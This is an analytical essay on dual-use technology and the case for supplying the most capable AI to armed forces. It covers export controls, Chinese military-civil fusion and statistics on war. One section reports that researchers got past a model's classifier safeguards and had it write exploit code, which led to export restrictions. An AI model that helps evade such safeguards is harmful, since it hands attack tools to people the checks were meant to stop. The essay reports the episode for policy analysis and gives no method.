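# Dual-use technology and the argument that the best available tools should serve national defence

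## The argument and its premises

The best-tools argument is the claim that a state should use the most capable technology available for its defence, and that the people who make that technology should supply it. Ministers, military planners, technology executives and some scholars make this argument. It is now chiefly about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and above all about artificial intelligence.

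The argument owes much of its present form to general-purpose AI models, which can do many unrelated tasks, from writing software to analysing intelligence. A company can train such a model for civilian customers, and an army can then use the same model for military work. Because an AI company does not depend on military customers, it has a real choice about whether it should sell to them and on what terms. A tank manufacturer hardly faces that choice, since armies are its market.

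### How advocates put it

In April 2026 Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services and police forces, posted *The Technological Republic, in brief* on the social network X. The post lists 22 points from a 2025 book by the company's chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the post had 32 million views within days. Many of the points, such as those on religion, the pay of public servants and the worth of different cultures, have little to do with weapons, but four set out the argument that the best available tools should serve national defence.

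Point 1 is that Silicon Valley owes a moral debt to the United States, which made its rise possible, so its engineers must take part in national defence. Point 5 is that AI weapons will be built regardless, because America's adversaries will not stop to debate them, and that the only open question is who builds them and why. Point 7 begins "If a U.S. Marine asks for a better rifle, we should build it", and Palantir applies the same rule to software. Point 12 is that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and an age of deterrence built on AI is about to begin. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains, either because the attack would fail (denial) or because the victim would retaliate (punishment).

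The point about the rifle separates the question of whether a war is right from the question of whether the soldiers in it should have good equipment. On this view, neither a country's debate over a military action abroad nor an engineer's opposition to it is a reason to leave the Marine with the worse rifle.

In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska use history to argue that Silicon Valley owes the country a debt. For a time after the Second World War, all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in what is now Silicon Valley. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made early personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. Karp and Zamiska complain that today's engineers enjoy American protection but bear none of the burden of providing it, and build photo-sharing apps instead. They also doubted that the companies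 behind large language models would let armed forces use them. That doubt was soon outdated, because by January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was planning to give its three million staff access to leading commercial models.

Karp (2023) had made much of the case earlier in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. He granted that fears about AI are "not unjustified" and wanted limits on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control, but he rejected a halt because rivals would not join it. He took from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea that the power to hurt an opponent is bargaining power, and concluded that a durable peace often depends on a credible threat of war. He also disclosed that Palantir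 has a stake in the debate, since American and allied agencies use its software to select targets. That stake is a reason to look for the same argument from people with less to gain, though it does not make his argument false.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) partly meets that test. It was a bipartisan American body of 15 members, including technology executives, security professionals and academics. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) opens with the convictions that AI is the typical dual-use technology and that China could overtake the United States in it within a decade. The commissioners expected AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms and missiles to move too fast for human operators to handle without machine help. They concluded that national security staff must have the best technology in the world. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt,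 the chair, and Robert Work, the vice chair, wanted those staff to have it "to defend themselves and us".

The commissioners attached more qualifications than Palantir later did. They held that forces can use autonomous weapons consistently with the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that govern how wars are fought, provided a human commander or operator authorises the use and engineers have designed and tested the weapons properly. They warned that unchecked use of these weapons around the world could make crises less stable and escalation more likely. They also wanted research and testing to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems before commanders relied on them.

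Over five years, the American government's case for the best tools has shifted from fielding AI once it has earned confidence to fielding it at commercial pace. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

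Advocates outside the United States say less about what engineers owe Silicon Valley's home country and more about the war in Ukraine. In the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), ministers observed that drones now kill more people in the war than traditional artillery does, and they predicted that the advantage will go to whoever equips its forces with new technology fastest. At the review's launch, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, argued that the most effective way to deter states with advanced forces is to be ready and to show it, according to the BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says*. The German defence company Helsing treats ethical concern as a reason to build advanced defence technology. It argues that open societies that care about ethics cannot leave this work to third parties, because whoever develops the technology settles the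 ethical trade-offs.

### Five premises

These versions differ in tone and in their assumptions, but they share a structure. The numbered list below gives the argument and what it would lose if each premise were false.

1. The war premise: war will persist, so every state must reckon with having to fight one. Without it, a state could spend the money and the talent on something else, and the later steps would hardly matter.
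2. The deterrence premise: strength prevents attack. Without it, better weapons might still help a state to win a war, but the argument could no longer claim to serve peace.
3. The rival premise: other states will build the technology whether or not this one does. Without it, rivals might agree to leave a weapon unbuilt, and restraint could make all of them safer.
4. The protection premise: a state owes its soldiers and civilians the safest means of defence it can provide. Without it, good equipment is only a matter of advantage, and a government that sends soldiers out with bad equipment has been careless but has wronged nobody.
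5. The best-tool premise: the most capable tool is the one to field. Without it, the other four premises show only that a state needs tools good enough for the job, and those may be older, cheaper or better tested.
6. Therefore a state should field the most capable technology it can get, and those who make it should supply it.

The war premise and the deterrence premise are consistent if the war premise is about the danger of war. Some states will always be willing to attack if they expect to gain by it, and strength keeps them from expecting to. On this reading, the argument doesn't depend on predicting any particular war. The premises can seem to conflict because a state strong enough to prevent every attack would have no wars to fight, and point 14 of Palantir's own list credits American power with nearly a century without war between great powers.

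Deterrence and protection are separate reasons for the same policy. Deterrence is meant to prevent a war and protection matters once one begins, so a person who thinks deterrence unreliable can still want the Marine to have the better rifle. Both reasons, however, depend on the best-tool premise. If the most capable system on paper fails in the field, it neither deters an enemy for long nor keeps a soldier alive. Doubts about the tool therefore damage the argument more than doubts about deterrence alone.

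Advocates are more confident in the best-tool premise than their own evidence warrants. In *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report, NSCAI predicts that AI will identify targets more accurately and reduce harm to civilians nearby, which would also support the protection premise. But the commissioners also wrote that advantage will depend on a military's data, networks and ways of operating, as well as its algorithms and weapons, which makes a better model one factor among several. They added that American forces would still be at a disadvantage without the right concepts for using AI.

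The premise about rivals also needs more support. *Palantir’s Manifesto Is a Return to American Tradition*, an article in The American Mind by a supporter of Karp's, compares AI to the arrival of gunpowder, which a state had to master if it wanted to remain a force in the world, whether or not it liked the consequences. The comparison is persuasive because gunpowder worked and a state without it was at the mercy of states that had it. But the fact that a rival is building something is not by itself a reason to copy it. The rival may be wasting its money or building something that endangers its owner, or there may be a cheaper defence. The gunpowder comparison assumes that matching the rival is the best response, and that assumption needs evidence for each technology.

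### Four conclusions

The argument's conclusion combines four claims that people often defend as one: a state may field the best tools, it should field them, their makers should supply them, and the makers should do so without conditions. Each claim needs more support than the one before, and a reader can accept the earlier ones while rejecting the later ones.

The claim that a state *may* field the best tools assumes the least. It requires only that the state has a right to defend itself and that its forces can use the tools within the law of armed conflict. The commission's finding on autonomous weapons is a claim of this kind. If it is correct, such weapons are permissible under certain conditions, but buying them may still be unwise.

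To argue that a state *should* field a tool, an advocate has to show that it would do more good than harm, counting its price, its failures and the reactions of other states. The tool must also do better than the alternatives on which the state could have spent the same effort. Both comparisons require all five premises. Hegseth's sentence about speed and imperfect alignment is a comparison of this kind. Whether it is right depends on the sizes of the two risks, and his memorandum contains no estimate of either.

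Even if a state is right to buy the best available tools, it does not follow that any particular company has a duty to make them, just as a state may need doctors in its army without every doctor having a duty to enlist. The argument therefore needs a further premise linking the state's need to the company's obligation. Karp and Zamiska base the obligation on a debt to one's country. But such a debt could be met in many ways, and an engineer might reply that paying taxes or writing medical software is enough. Helsing appeals to a civic duty to preserve freedom, which does not depend on any past favour. Because that duty falls on citizens generally, it explains less well why software companies in particular should build weapons.

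In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), the company's president, Brad Smith, argued that those who defend the country deserve the best technology, and that a company that withdraws from the market loses much of its chance to influence how armies use its products. He promised to engage in the public debate about AI weapons and to support employees who wanted to move to other work. His argument is the more practical one, but it holds only as long as the company has that influence.

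The strength of a company's duty to supply a tool also depends on whether its refusal would leave the state without it. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested in 2018, and that Palantir took over the work. When another supplier is able and willing to provide the tool, the duty seems to fall on the industry as a whole. The duty on a single company is strongest when no other company can make the tool.

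The most far-reaching demand is for supply *without conditions*. Smith came close to it in December 2018, when he promised the American military "all the technology we create. Full stop" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access to ‘all the technology’*, 2018). Hegseth made it policy by ordering officials to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. Such an all-lawful-uses term lets a military use a product for anything the law allows, without limits set by the supplier.

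To defend that term, an advocate has to show that the law and the elected government already draw the right limits, and that a maker's own limits would add nothing worth having. The democratic case for it is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. The case against it is that the maker knows how its model fails, and the buyer may not. The rifle comparison is of limited use here, because a gunsmith hands over a finished object, whereas Hegseth's 30-day rule commits the military to a steady stream of new models from the same suppliers, each with undiscovered faults. A company can therefore accept the duty to supply and still insist on terms, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in a February 2026 statement.

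### The main objections

Critics dispute almost every step. Some point to the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to be safer makes another less safe, so both arm; a writer in The Nation (2025) saw a new global technological arms race in Karp's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper quoted by Outlook Business, warns that a push for an AI superweapon would provoke hostile countermeasures. Others object that the most capable AI may be unreliable, endanger the state that owns it, or give a government new power over its own citizens. The political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted in DW's *Palantir* (2026), called Palantir's list "Technofascism pure!" Some engineers hold that nobody is obliged to help a state kill people.

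## What makes a technology dual-use or general-purpose

Export officials, scientists and military buyers mean different things by "dual-use". Export officials mean a product that perhaps should not leave the country, scientists mean a finding that somebody could misuse, and military buyers mean a civilian product that the army ought to have. The best-tools argument relies on the buyers' sense. But a government that equips its army with civilian technology will usually also want to keep that technology from hostile armies, and then it needs the export officials' sense as well.

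### Meanings of dual-use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". Read literally, that covers boots, flour and spreadsheets, so the regulation lists the items that exporters need authorisation to send out of the Union. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, gives ten categories, ranging from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and navigation equipment. An exporter also needs authorisation for an unlisted item once the authorities warn that it may go to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to arms production in a country under an arms embargo, so an unlisted machine tool can need a licence for one customer but not another.

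The European list follows international agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, a pact of about forty governments on conventional arms and the technology behind them. Its members set out in the *Initial Elements* (1996) to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of such goods, and they still revise the *Control Lists*, most recently in December 2025. Russia and Ukraine are members, but China is not.

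To be listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement's published criteria (2018), an item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Officials also consider whether buyers can get it outside the member states, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. A militarily important item can therefore be a poor candidate if it is widely sold outside the member states. Evans (2009), in an Oxford thesis on the arrangement, found that all cooperation on export controls makes similar assumptions, namely that governments know whom the controls are against, can control transfers across borders, and can define the items. AI models make all of these assumptions less likely to hold.

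In research ethics, "dual-use" describes knowledge that can be put to both helpful and harmful uses. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to make mice infertile for pest control reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. They shipped nothing abroad, but a reader of their paper might have tried the same change on smallpox. Whether a use is helpful or harmful doesn't depend on whether it is military or civilian, since an army's vaccine programme can be a good use and a civilian's crime a bad one. Export controls mostly don't cover such work, because they exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

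Defence procurement officials are interested in whether a technology moves from military to civilian use (a *spin-off*) or the other way (a *spin-on*). In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) points out that commercial industry pays for most AI development, whereas the federal government paid for earlier military technologies. The decision-makers he surveyed and interviewed at AI firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which he considers among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Export officials consider it dangerous that a civilian product can easily become a military one, but Bowne sees an opportunity that slow procurement wastes.

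### General-purpose technologies

Economists use a separate term, "general-purpose technology", for technologies that matter because they spread widely. In *General purpose technologies: "Engines of growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such a technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes invention in those industries more productive. The steam engine and the electric motor are standard examples. Computer chips show how the technology and the industries that use it improve each other. Better chips make it worth designing better hearing aids, and demand from makers of hearing aids and many other devices in turn makes it worth improving the chips.

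The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied the idea to the balance of power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. The usual explanation is that they rise by dominating the newest industries. German firms led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argued that the United States pulled ahead because its manufacturers adopted machine tools so widely.

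If Ding is right, having many people who can use a good AI model matters more than being the first to own the best one. That weakens the best-tools argument but doesn't refute it. His evidence comes from a handful of industrial revolutions, and a country's economic power over fifty years is different from its army's chances in a war within the next year.

Many scholars already treat AI as a general-purpose technology, though whether it is one in this sense depends on its effect on whole economies, not on how many tasks a single model can do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy and is hard to detect. Hatz still thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because it is useful to learn that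 a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### Five technologies compared

A technology can be dual-use because civilian and military users rely on the same science, the same factories or the same finished product. The closer the shared part is to the finished product, the harder it is to supply one group and refuse the other.

| Technology | What civilian and military users share | Who leads | Can anyone separate out the military use? |
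|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia synthesis | Science, factory and product | Chemical companies | Only at a later stage, where factories make explosives |
| Satellite navigation | Science and satellites, but not all signals | States, and at first their armed forces | Partly, through encrypted signals and limits on receivers |
| Enriched uranium | Science and factory | States and the firms they license | Yes, by measurement and inspection |
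| Hobby drone | Science, factory and product | Civilian firms, above all in China | Hardly |
| Language model | Science, factory and product | Civilian firms in the United States and China | Partly, while the maker runs it on its own servers |

The chemist Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and the company BASF opened the first large plant in 1913 to make fertiliser. A year later the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, the usual raw material for explosives. German factories turned ammonia into nitric acid, which they used to make munitions. No government could have banned the process without giving up the fertiliser, and the process now helps feed nearly half of humanity.

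Uranium is easier to control because inspectors can measure the difference between civilian and weapons material. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90. However, the same plant can make both. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work, and reaching 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90. Reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths. A state with a large civilian enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than the percentages suggest, so inspectors watch the plant as well as its product.

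The United States built its satellite navigation system, GPS, for its armed forces and then let everyone use it. Until May 2000, the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Drivers and foreign governments could own receivers but had no control over the service, which is partly why the European Union and China built their own systems. Export officials can also single out receivers that work at missile speeds, because drivers don't need that capability.

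No technical threshold separates a civilian hobby drone from a military one. The same camera can film a wedding or find a trench, and a cheap release mechanism lets the drone drop bombs. Both armies in Ukraine have used hobby drones in these ways. Inspecting the drone's hardware would not reveal what its buyer meant to do with it.

All five technologies are dual-use, but most are not general-purpose in the economists' sense. Enriched uranium has a few uses and hobby drones have dozens, yet neither has changed how most other industries invent things. Satellite navigation comes closer, because banks and telephone networks rely on its clocks. AI is the strongest candidate of the five, though it takes decades to tell whether a technology fully qualifies.

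### What is different about general-purpose AI models

Civilian and military users can share a finished general-purpose AI model to an extent that is unusual even among dual-use goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. On 28 February 2026, Claude was also the most popular free app in Apple's American store. The military versions may run on classified networks and under different terms, but they did not require a separate technology.

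The armed forces are a small customer for AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, so even the full value of its contract would have been less than half of one per cent of a year's revenue. A defence ministry in that position can't use its budget to direct the technology's development, as it once did with missiles and early computer chips, and must persuade, regulate or compel companies instead.

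A model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Unlike a stolen tank, copied weights remain with their owner, who loses only exclusive possession of them. Rivals can also imitate a model without stealing it, through distillation, which involves sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

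A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model after selling access to it. GPS is a precedent, since its operator could blur the signal, but an AI company can make much finer changes. It can block one kind of request while allowing others, or switch the model off. It loses this control over any copy of the weights that someone else holds, so a company that publishes its weights cannot recall or correct them. Military customers benefit from quick repairs, but they also risk having the maker, or its government, take the tool away.

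Finding software flaws shows why a model's military use is hard to separate from its other uses. A defender asks the model to list a program's weaknesses and repair them, and an attacker needs the same list. Both also write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break in. Defenders use them to prove that a flaw is real. The difference lies in what the person does next, and that information is not available to the model.

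Anthropic dealt with dual use by selling one model as two products. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the main safeguard is a set of smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that watch each exchange and stop requests that look dangerous. They also block ambiguous requests, such as searches for vulnerabilities, and, as a safety margin, some requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attackers but also frustrates more honest programmers.

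### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls on dual-use goods. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including American defenders. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the order to be the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips.

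The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later tested other models, and all of them could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

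Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the capability in Amazon's report fails the Wassenaar test of foreign availability, because a Chinese company already offers it. Mythos 5 passes the test. By Anthropic's own account, it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so a foreign government could not get the equivalent elsewhere. Since Fable and Mythos are one model, only the safeguards prevent a Fable user from using those abilities. The government's general worry was therefore reasonable, even if this particular breach was small.

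It is much less clear that the government chose the right legal instrument. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. Weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly shut out foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault. Outputs might count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build attack tools. Access is the weakest basis for control, because American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to change that.

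Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is even more sceptical. Giving a foreigner on American soil access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released", and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department could answer that distillation lets a user extract the technology anyway. But a determined engineer can also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished program, and the rules do not treat handing over the finished program as a release. The letter relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. European law might reach further, since it counts making software available electronically to someone outside the Union as an export, but a court would still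 have to decide whether answering questions makes the software itself available.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models, according to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A dispute over exported centrifuges could not have been settled by altering them remotely.

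The episode also gave the government influence that the text of export law does not obviously provide. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". The shutdown also reportedly renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. The most capable model available to a US ally may be one that Washington can switch off, which is a reason for the ally to consider a somewhat worse model that it can run itself.

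R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* concludes more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This slightly overstates the case, because a company's servers are a chokepoint of a kind, and Anthropic did cut off its users within hours. But that control worked only because the company held the weights and obeyed. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews would instead control advanced chips, which officials can count and trace, much as governments control the raw materials for nuclear weapons.

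### Military-civil fusion

Export controls slow the transfer of civilian technology to foreign armies. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to get civilian technology to its own army faster, and also to move military research, people and money into the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to direct it in 2017. The policy is similar to what the best-tools argument recommends, except that the state does much more to arrange the transfers.

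The results of China's military-civil fusion are harder to establish than its aims. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looks for them in AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and institutes with long military ties were still the leading suppliers, but private firms and civilian universities from outside the traditional defence industry had become important too. Contract notices show who sells to the military, but not whether the products work or whether the firms sold willingly.

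American advocates sometimes describe the policy as further along than this. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, contrasts a "tight integration" of AI companies and the military in China with an American defence establishment that has too little computing infrastructure and buys too slowly. The description of the American side was soon out of date. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI models and services on classified systems, though not with Anthropic, whose products it was trying to remove after a dispute over terms.

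Fusion also undermines the way export officials sort buyers. The Wassenaar Arrangement advises exporters to ask whether a customer has links to the armed forces, even when the stated use is civilian. Where a government encourages every capable firm to work with its army, a customer who truthfully reports no such links today may have them next year. Since 2022 the United States has responded by restricting exports of advanced chips to China as a whole, not just to suspect buyers. These limits affect Chinese hospitals and carmakers as well as the army, although the Wassenaar members undertook, according to the WTO, that their arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions".

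## Whether war is inevitable

People who call war inevitable may mean that there will always be a war somewhere, that another state may attack their own, that great powers will fight each other again, or that war is permanent in a world without a common government. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. A citizen of Costa Rica, which abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, can be sure that fighting will continue in Sudan and Myanmar and still think an invasion of Costa Rica very unlikely.

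### Anarchy or invention

The claim about a world without a common government comes from realism, a school of thought that explains states' behaviour mainly by their power and the lack of any authority above them. Realists call that lack "anarchy", without implying disorder. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz argued that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". A citizen with a grievance can go to court, and fear of the police discourages him from settling it with a gun, but a state has no police to call. Waltz concluded that force is always possible between states, which is a weaker claim than saying that any two of them will fight.

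John Mearsheimer took the argument further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Great powers want to survive, they can all harm one another, and none can be certain what the others intend now or will intend in twenty years. He inferred that a state is safest when it is much stronger than all the others, so even a state that doesn't want to conquer anybody will try to gain power at its rivals' expense. On this view, a change of government in Beijing or Washington would not end the competition between them.

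The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought that war could disappear. In a 1940 essay, *Warfare Is Only an Invention*, she compared it to writing and trial by jury, which only some peoples had. Her main example was the Inuit, who quarrelled and sometimes killed each other but, she wrote, did not organise one group to fight another. She argued that people give up an invention when they see its faults and have something better, as they gave up trial by ordeal for trial by jury. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), the political scientist John Mueller argued that developed countries were already giving up major war, as they had given up duelling and slavery, which were also once respectable.

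One weakness of the comparison with duelling is that a state cannot refuse an invasion the way a man could refuse a duel by accepting some damage to his reputation. War would therefore disappear only if every state able to start one gave it up, and a single exception is enough to make its neighbours keep armies. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency. Their example shows that states can stop preparing to fight each other without a common government to make them, although both still arm against Russia.

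### The wars of 2025

The standard figures on armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose records begin in 1946. UCDP counted 65 conflicts in 2025 with a government on at least one side, more than in any earlier year, according to Uppsala University's announcement, *UCDP*. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, which UCDP defines as conflicts that cause at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. In all, organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

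That total covers more than war. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), attributes about 153,000 deaths to battles in which a government took part and 14,500 to fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels. The other 76,500 dead were civilians whom governments or armed groups killed deliberately. PRIO's announcement calls the whole total "battle-related", which is misleading because these civilians make up nearly a third of the dead.

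Deliberate killings of civilians account for the entire increase in deaths from 2024. The total rose by about 58,000, while Rustad reports that these killings rose by about 62,000, from 14,200. Most of them took place in Sudan, above all after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher. Deaths in battles involving governments fell slightly from 2024 but were still very high by recent standards, as more of them occurred in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

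*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists the eight conflicts between states. Russia fought Ukraine, India fought Pakistan, Pakistan fought Afghanistan, and Thailand fought Cambodia. Israel fought Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthis. These conflicts differ greatly in size. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of the world's battle-related deaths, yet it counts as one conflict, as does the border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia.

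These figures show that wars still happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how much danger any particular state faces. Bartlett's list includes only 13 of the world's nearly 200 states, and several of those were the attackers. The other 57 conflicts were within states, where the enemy is usually a rebel group.

The figures also don't show what caused the increase. The Uppsala researchers wrote that the record number of conflicts between states supports the view that the American-led order is ending. But one of them, Therése Pettersson, told Bartlett that the data could not establish a causal link with American policy, and that the rise began before the current administration. The increase from two conflicts to eight in two years also involves small numbers, and researchers would need a much longer record to tell whether war is becoming more or less common.

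### The dispute over a long decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of all kinds, from murder to war between states, has declined over the centuries. The years since 1945 seemed to support this. *Apparent decline of war*, a news item from about the same time as the book, reported that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1940s. Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers have not fought a general war in it, though Palantir's list extends it to nearly a century.

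Whether the great powers have avoided fighting each other depends on how one counts the Korean War (1950 to 1953), in which American and Chinese armies fought. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) notes that he and his colleagues also list the Soviet Union as a participant, unlike the usual data set.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Pinker prefers deaths as a share of the world's population, which approximate an average person's risk of dying in war. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset prefers absolute numbers. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he objects that dividing by world population assumes, in effect, that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Because the population has grown so much in 200 years, the division will nearly always produce a decline. Both measures are reasonable for different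 questions. A falling share means that the average person is less likely to die in war, but not that wars have become rarer or smaller.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines whether the long peace could be luck. The question is hard because wars vary so much in size. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. If human heights varied in the same way around their real average, most Americans would be about 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring that population would meet long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out, just as a long run without a very large war might suggest that such wars had ended.

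Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He kept the year in which each war began and replaced its size with one drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. He repeated this many times to produce imaginary histories in which the risk of a large war never changed. He then compared them with what really happened, counting a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

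Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. About 62 per cent of Clauset's simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11 per cent contained one at least as violent as the era of the world wars. A long peace would therefore often occur even if the likelihood of large wars had not changed. Clauset calculated that the current peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 95 per cent standard. In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent over a century.

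Clauset found no clear change in the risk of large wars, but this does not show that the risk stayed the same, because large wars are so rare that only a huge change would show up clearly. He accepts this, and concludes only that any change was not dramatic. His imaginary histories also draw on the sizes of wars after 1945, so they already contain some of the peace that he is testing. The war in Ukraine is a large war, but it is little evidence either way. Large wars began about once every 12.8 years during the long peace, and at that rate at least one was due after 2003.

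The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a bleaker conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-term decline in war under any of several definitions, though states did start fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he put the chance of a war that kills more than one per cent of humanity in battle at about 13 per cent over the next century, if people keep fighting 50 wars per century. Escalation frightened him most. He estimated that a war that has killed 1,000 people in battle has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to the countries fighting it as the First World War was.

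*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become very large. The researchers found that this happens mainly because the fighting intensifies, and less because it starts out intense or lasts a long time. Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very deadly, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. That finding rests on only 22 conflicts. If it is right, a government cannot assume that a small war with a neighbour will stay small.

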